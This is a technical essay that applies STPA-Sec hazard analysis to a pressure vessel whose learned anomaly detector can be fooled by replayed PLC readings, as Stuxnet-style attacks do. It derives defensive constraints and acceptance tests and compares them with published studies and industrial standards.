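Gas enters the vessel through an inlet valve and leaves through an outlet valve. The normal pressure is 10 bar, and the vessel could burst above 16 bar. With the outlet blocked, the pressure rises by 0.5 bar a minute. The operator has orders to shut the plant down at 12 bar, eight minutes before the pressure would reach 16. If the operator takes up to three minutes to respond and the shutdown takes another minute to stop the rise, four minutes remain to discover the problem.

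The loss is injury to staff or destruction of the vessel. The hazard is pressure above 16 bar, so the constraint is that pressure must stay at or below 16 bar. The control structure has four parts.

| Part | What it receives | What it sends |
|---|---|---|
| PLC | Pressure and flow readings | Commands to both valves, readings to the SCADA system |
| SCADA system | Readings from the PLC | Displays for the operator, records for the data store |
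| Learned detector | Records from the data store | An alarm to the operator, or nothing |
| Operator | Displays and alarms | A shutdown command, through a button wired directly to the valves |

*Anomaly Detection for a Water Treatment System Using Unsupervised Machine Learning* (2017) describes a similar layout in SWaT. *A Cyber-Twin Based Honeypot for Gathering Threat Intelligence* (2025) uses a digital copy of a six-stage water treatment plant in which the SCADA workstation can also load control code into every PLC. An intruder on that workstation could therefore change the programs that supply its readings.

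Most pressure vessels also have a mechanical relief valve, which needs no data. The example leaves it out so that the outcome depends only on feedback, but a real plant should keep one. MIT's *Protecting our energy infrastructure* reports that researchers found a similar risk at a small power plant, which relied on software instead of mechanical devices to keep its turbines from spinning out of control.

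The detector sends no commands to the process, so in this analysis it is part of the operator's feedback and not a controller. *RL-STPA* (2026) reinterprets the steps of STPA for learned programs that do control a process. If engineers let the detector shut down the vessel automatically, it would become a controller, and they would have to look for its own unsafe control actions, such as shutting down too late.

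### A silent detector and a missing shutdown

The operator's shutdown command can be unsafe in four ways. The operator might fail to give it when the pressure is high, give it when stopping would do harm, give it too late, or cancel it before the pressure has fallen. The analysis below covers the first case.

Khan and Madnick, in *Cybersafety*, find the contexts in which a command is unsafe by listing the variables the controller needs to know and checking every combination of their values. For the vessel, these are the true pressure (normal or high), the displayed pressure (normal or high) and the detector (silent or in alarm), which make eight combinations. Failing to command a shutdown is unsafe in the four where the true pressure is high. The display or the detector warns the operator in three of those, but in the fourth the display is normal and the detector is silent, so the operator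 has no warning.

A full replay produces exactly this combination:

1. Malware in the PLC closes the outlet valve and substitutes old readings for the live ones.
2. The true pressure rises, while the PLC's memory still holds about 10 bar.
3. The SCADA system displays 10 bar and stores it.
4. The detector scores the stored readings as normal and raises no alarm.
5. The operator takes the display and the silent detector as two confirmations that the pressure is normal, and does not order a shutdown.
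6. The pressure passes 16 bar.

The operator's mistake is to count one source twice, since the display and the detector both depend on the PLC's memory. How much the silence is worth depends on the kind of attack. Suppose the operator starts with a 10 per cent suspicion that someone is attacking the plant, and that the detector stays silent through 98 per cent of normal periods and 10 per cent of unconcealed attacks. If the operator could rule out a replay, silence would reduce the suspicion to

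(0.10 × 0.10) / (0.10 × 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.98) ≈ 0.011

or about 1 per cent. During a full replay, the detector stays silent as often as it does in normal operation, 98 per cent of the time. If a full replay is the only attack the operator suspects, the calculation becomes

(0.10 × 0.98) / (0.10 × 0.98 + 0.90 × 0.98) = 0.10

and the suspicion should stay at 10 per cent.

### Constraints on the readings

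The scenario works because every pressure reading passes through the PLC. The constraint is therefore that at least one measurement of each hazardous quantity must reach the monitor without passing through the controller it monitors. The monitor is the computer that compares readings and passes alarms to the operator. A second pressure gauge with its own wiring to the monitor would meet the constraint for pressure. To test this, engineers can hold the PLC's reported pressure at a fixed value, raise the real pressure slightly within the safe range, and check that the monitor receives the change.

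They also need to list every computer that can alter the second gauge's settings. *Linking the Oil and Gas (O&G) Industry to Improve Cybersecurity* warns that attackers who hijack unencrypted communications can send false device status to an instrument-management system's console. Malware on that system could do much the same.

The constraint may need to cover more than the hazardous quantity. In Khan and Madnick's study of a generator, the voltage regulator could issue an unsafe command after receiving a false report about a circuit breaker outside its control loop. They found this scenario because they had listed the breaker's status among the information the regulator needed. For the vessel, a similar analysis would add the positions of the two valves to the constraint.

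The analyst then has to ask how the new gauge could also be wrong. If both gauges are the same model, a single technique might falsify the calibration of both, as Langner inferred for the pressure controllers at Natanz. So the independent gauge must use a different physical principle from the primary one or be of a different make. For example, a strain gauge on the outside of the vessel could measure how far the wall stretches as pressure rises. Engineers can test this constraint by loading a wrong calibration into the primary gauge and checking that the same change cannot alter the other.

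The replayed readings in the scenario are genuine but old, so readings must also carry proof that they are recent. Signed timestamps can provide this if the sensor adds them and a monitor outside the PLC checks them. Because four minutes are available for discovery, the monitor must reject any reading older than that. In a loop like Stuxnet's, the readings get 21 seconds older with each pass, so a four-minute limit would first reject them on the twelfth pass, after 231 seconds. This would leave the operator almost no margin, so a limit of a few seconds would be much better. Engineers can test the constraint by sending the monitor correctly signed readings on either side of the limit and then sending none. The monitor should accept only the recent readings and raise an alarm when none arrive.

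STPA-Sec also covers correct commands that the process never carries out. The PLC's records might show an open outlet valve although no gas is leaving. The monitor must therefore compare commands with their physical effects. In the vessel, the commands recorded during the attack would imply a steady pressure, while the independent gauge would show it rising by 0.5 bar per minute.

This comparison has to allow for the time the process takes to respond. *Bridging Both Worlds in Semantics and Time* (2023) demonstrates this on a chemical-dosing process modelled on the incident reported at the waterworks in Oldsmar, Florida, in 2021. The tank kept filling for about 4.7 seconds after the equipment switched off, so the detector waited that long before checking the effect of a suspicious command. The attack began at about 97 seconds, and the detector raised an alarm at about 101, after finding a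 mismatch in both the commands and the process. Both mismatches also appeared at about 90 seconds, before the attack, so requiring both did not remove every false alarm. As with the simulation check, the measurement has to come from outside the PLC.

Engineers can test this constraint by lowering the target pressure by 0.2 bar and checking that the independent gauge follows within the expected time. They can then check that the monitor raises an alarm when given a record in which the pressure does not respond.

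### Constraints on the operator's response

The operator in the scenario relies on the absence of alarms, so the constraint is that the absence of alarms must never be the only reason to keep operating. The plant can meet this constraint by requiring the operator to check the independent gauge at set intervals, and by replacing a green "normal" light with a message such as "no anomaly found in the PLC data". A regular signal that the detector is running also helps, because a crashed detector raises no alarms either, but this signal cannot show that the detector's inputs are live.

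A drill can test whether operators follow the rule. The trainer shows them a normal display, a silent detector and a high reading on the independent gauge, and gives them three minutes to order a shutdown. Passing one drill they expected is weak evidence of what they would do on a routine night shift. Thron and colleagues, who link human reliability analysis with STPA, criticise cyber risk assessments for assuming that people perform consistently, and safety analyses for treating human actions too simply.

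In some plants, operators have less than three minutes to respond. Khan and Madnick cite a typical design limit of 12 seconds for a generator running with a full-load magnetic field and no load, after which its iron core overheats. An operator could not check a gauge and respond in that time. Khan and Madnick recommend a protective relay, a device that disconnects equipment when a measured quantity passes a limit. A pressure switch wired to the inlet valve could protect the vessel in the same way.

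Adding a gauge changes the control structure, so the analyst has to repeat the analysis. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) describes doing this for systems that use machine learning, for example after designers add an automatic warning system. Repeating the analysis for the vessel reveals a new unsafe control action, in which the operator keeps the plant running while the two pressure readings disagree. Designers must therefore define a safe response to such disagreement.

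That response must not give the attacker more control. In one of Khan and Madnick's scenarios, an attacker sends false feedback to convince the operator that the voltage regulator is faulty. The operator then permits a manual override, which the attacker exploits. Khan and Madnick recommend showing the operator the generator's voltage by a separate route. The remedy is similar for Stuxnet, although its false readings gave the opposite impression, that nothing was wrong.

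For the vessel, the rule suggested for the tank would mean closing the inlet and leaving every protective device on until someone has read a local gauge. Engineers should test the rule with the independent reading too high and then too low, and check that the shutdown works when the PLC is compromised. The operator's button meets this last requirement because it is wired directly to the valves, whereas a shutdown command sent through the PLC might never arrive.

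### Acceptance tests with replay

Step 4 of the scenario assumes that the detector treats a recording as normal. The last constraint is that engineers must check this assumption by testing their own detector with full and partial replay before acceptance and after every retraining. Retraining can change the alarm threshold and the signals that the model relies on, so an old test result may no longer apply.

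The tests need data from a plant in a known abnormal state, either from a simulator or from a safe trial. Engineers can run the same event five times:

- with every reading live, to measure ordinary detection
- with one signal frozen at its last value
- with all signals from one PLC replayed
- with all signals from every PLC replayed, while the independent gauge stays live
- with every signal replayed, including the independent gauge

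In the fourth run, the monitor as a whole should raise an alarm within the four minutes available, even if the learned detector stays silent. In the fifth, engineers should expect alarms at about the false-alarm rate. A much higher rate may mean that the detector has found a join or a repetition, or that the recording was badly made. The fifth run has no pass mark for detection. It is meant to record what the system cannot detect, so that nobody later relies on the system for protection against a full replay.

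A few successful runs prove little. If the monitor really misses 5 per cent of replays, the chance that it catches all of n independent trials is 0.95ⁿ. With 59 trials,

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048

so 59 detections without a miss would support, with 95 per cent confidence, a claim that it misses fewer than 5 per cent. The trials have to differ from one another, because 59 repeats of one recording would count as a single trial. The result also applies only to the kinds of replay that the engineers tried.

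### The constraints applied to Stuxnet

Natanz is not known to have had a learned detector, so the table shows whether each constraint would have exposed the attack to a monitor or an operator.

| Constraint | Valve attack | Speed attack |
|---|---|---|
| Separate path for each hazardous quantity | Yes, if the attackers could not also de-calibrate the separate gauge | Yes, a separate speed sensor would have shown the change |
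| Different physical principle or make | Not by itself, because the vibration readings also passed through the infected PLC | Partly, because vibration sensors could detect cracking rotors but did not show their speed |
| Proof of freshness | Yes, if sensors signed their readings and a separate monitor checked them | Yes, if the drives signed their speeds, because frozen and recorded speeds are both old |
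| Commands compared with effects | Only with a true reading of pressure or valve position | Only with a true reading of speed |
| Silence never the sole ground for continuing | Not by itself, but it would have required another check | Not by itself, but it would have required another check |
| Defined response to disagreement | Not by itself, because the displayed readings gave no clear sign of trouble | Possibly, if isolated centrifuges beside normal speeds had counted as a disagreement |
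| Tests with replay | No, but they would have revealed the weakness beforehand | No, but a test with frozen values would have revealed the weakness beforehand |

The separate feedback path provides most of the protection, so a designer who can make only one change should probably add a separate gauge that nobody can configure over the network.

### Decisions the method leaves to engineers

That last recommendation is a judgement that STPA-Sec does not supply. The method yields constraints but does not rank them, give a probability of attack or specify how many gauges to install. *RL-STPA* describes STPA as a worst-case method. An analyst can therefore conclude that a replay could lead to an explosion without learning whether preventing it is more urgent than repairing a corroded pipe.

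The numbers in the vessel example come from elsewhere. The rate at which the pressure rises comes from the process, the three minutes from drills, and the gauge noise from measurements. Engineers must also decide how many unnecessary shutdowns the plant can tolerate.

Cost can sometimes settle the matter without a precise probability. Khan and Madnick compare a relay costing about $6,000 with a generator worth about $11 million. Leaving aside installation and upkeep, the relay pays for itself if it reduces the chance of losing the generator over its lifetime by

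6,000 / 11,000,000 ≈ 0.00055

or about one in 1,800. The cost of an outage, which they put at several million dollars, makes the case stronger. Engineers would need better estimates to choose between two expensive remedies.

Analysts also use judgement at the start, when they choose which hazards to consider. In *A Systems Approach for Eliciting Mission-Centric Security Requirements*, Carter, Bakirtzis and colleagues (2017) applied a modified STPA-Sec to a small reconnaissance drone after questioning two commanders and two system designers. They require only a set of hazards with a reasonable chance of occurring, not an exhaustive list. Deciding what is reasonable requires an informal estimate of probability, even though the method itself does not use one.

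### Published applications

Recent work on machine learning and STPA-Sec focuses on medical devices. *SAMD* (2026) presents a tool for finding ways to inject false data into devices that use machine learning, a problem similar to deceiving a detector. It finds that existing automation of STPA leaves out STPA-Sec. One web application, WebSTAMP, supports both methods but offers only limited automation of the search for external threats.

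*Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (2025) similarly concludes that three older tools, A-STPA, XSTAMPP and SafetyHAT, focus on device failures and not malicious attacks. It also mentions DeepSTPA, a version of STPA for failures in the development and use of learned systems. An engineer using one of the older tools for the vessel might find the stuck gauge but would have to add the replay by hand.

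The closest published work on industrial plants is an MIT study, Khan's *Identification and Mitigation of Cyber Vulnerabilities in Industrial Control Systems* (2019). It analyses the gas turbine at the university's Central Utilities Plant, which supplies the campus with electricity, heating and cooling. In one scenario, the turbine controller opens the gas valve too far while a reprogrammed protection system lets the temperature exceed its limit. Khan compares this scenario with Triton, malware disclosed in 2017 that targeted the safety controllers of a Saudi industrial plant.

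Khan also gives an example of false feedback in which a fire-sprinkler controller receives malicious data and starts the sprinklers too late. His remedy is a fire extinguisher that management is required to have properly maintained. Similarly, management must ensure that the independent gauge on the vessel stays calibrated.

Khan and Madnick extended the approach to the electricity system of a plant with a 21-megawatt gas turbine generator. They found that the plant lacked a relay to protect the generator from an excessive ratio of voltage to frequency. Engineers traditionally fit such relays only to generators above 100 megawatts. Their other recommendations include paper copies of operating procedures in the control room, in case an attacker alters the electronic ones, and stricter rules for contractors' access to equipment.

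Both studies produced specific, practical requirements, but neither measured how many vulnerabilities the analysts had missed. Khan's study covered one controller and one control action. Khan and Madnick analyzed the voltage regulator in detail and illustrated how the analysis would continue for the operator.

A full analysis takes much longer. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) estimates that a small system with five components and 20 control actions can produce 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios. In the vessel example, the PLC can open or close either valve and the operator can order a shutdown, for a total of five control actions. At the same rate, these would produce 20 unsafe control actions and 80 loss scenarios, and the worked example followed only one of those scenarios. A complete analysis of the vessel would therefore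 add to the seven constraints derived here for replay.

### Evidence on repeatability

*Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods* (Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, 2022) provides the most direct evidence on whether STPA gives consistent results. It tested STPA and two other system-based methods by checking whether analysts repeated their own results and whether those results matched a benchmark. STPA identified the most risks, but its reliability and validity were weak to moderate, and the differences between the three methods were not statistically significant.

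*Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks* (McCormack, Read and Hulme) reports a better result for STPA, which had the highest hit rate of four methods and the second-lowest false alarm rate against a benchmark analysis. But a different analyst applied each method, so the study cannot separate the quality of the method from the skill of the analyst. The system was also hypothetical and involved manual work, with no attacker.

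Using several analysts may help. Dallat and Salmon, in *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*, studied a different method, Net-HARMS, and found that individuals performed poorly but that pooling their analyses improved validity significantly. Experts also thought that some of the supposed false alarms might be real risks missing from the benchmark. If one analyst has a 40 per cent chance of finding a particular scenario, four who work independently have a chance of

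1 − 0.6⁴ ≈ 0.87

that at least one of them finds it. Analysts with the same training are not fully independent, so the real gain is probably smaller.

The analysts in these tests did not use STPA-Sec and were not asked to find a replay. But the results suggest that a plant should have several people write loss scenarios separately before they compare them. Ideally, the group would include a control engineer, an operator and someone who knows how the instruments get their settings.

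### Comparison with industrial standards

Plants that adopt the constraints will usually also work with existing standards. IEC 61511 covers safety instrumented systems (the instruments, logic and valves that bring a process to a safe state) in the process industries. The IEC 62443 series covers the security of industrial control systems. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a broader guide, SP 800-82, whose current edition is *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023).

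A safety instrumented system may provide an independent pressure reading. It meets the separate-path constraint only if the reading reaches the monitor without passing through the PLC and an attacker cannot change both the safety system and the PLC from one computer. Attackers also target safety controllers, as they did with the Triton malware. Engineers therefore have to trace the safety system's readings and settings as carefully as the PLC's, whatever standard the safety system was built to.

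The NIST guide is voluntary for private companies. It has separate sections on safety systems, the field level where sensors and actuators connect, time synchronisation and anomaly detection. These subjects correspond to the constraints on separate paths, freshness and testing, so a plant could add the constraints to its existing security programme.

NIST's *Protecting Information and System Integrity in Industrial Control System Environments* (2022) includes behavioural anomaly detection among the protective capabilities it demonstrates with commercial products. If such a product learns from process readings that all pass through one controller, it has the same weakness as the detector on the vessel.

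The next edition of SP 800-82 could include a requirement to test learned anomaly detectors with full and partial replay, and to state which of their inputs share a controller. This would fit within the scope of NIST's *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026), which in January proposed new or expanded guidance on behavioural anomaly detection, artificial intelligence and machine learning in industrial systems. Comments closed in February.
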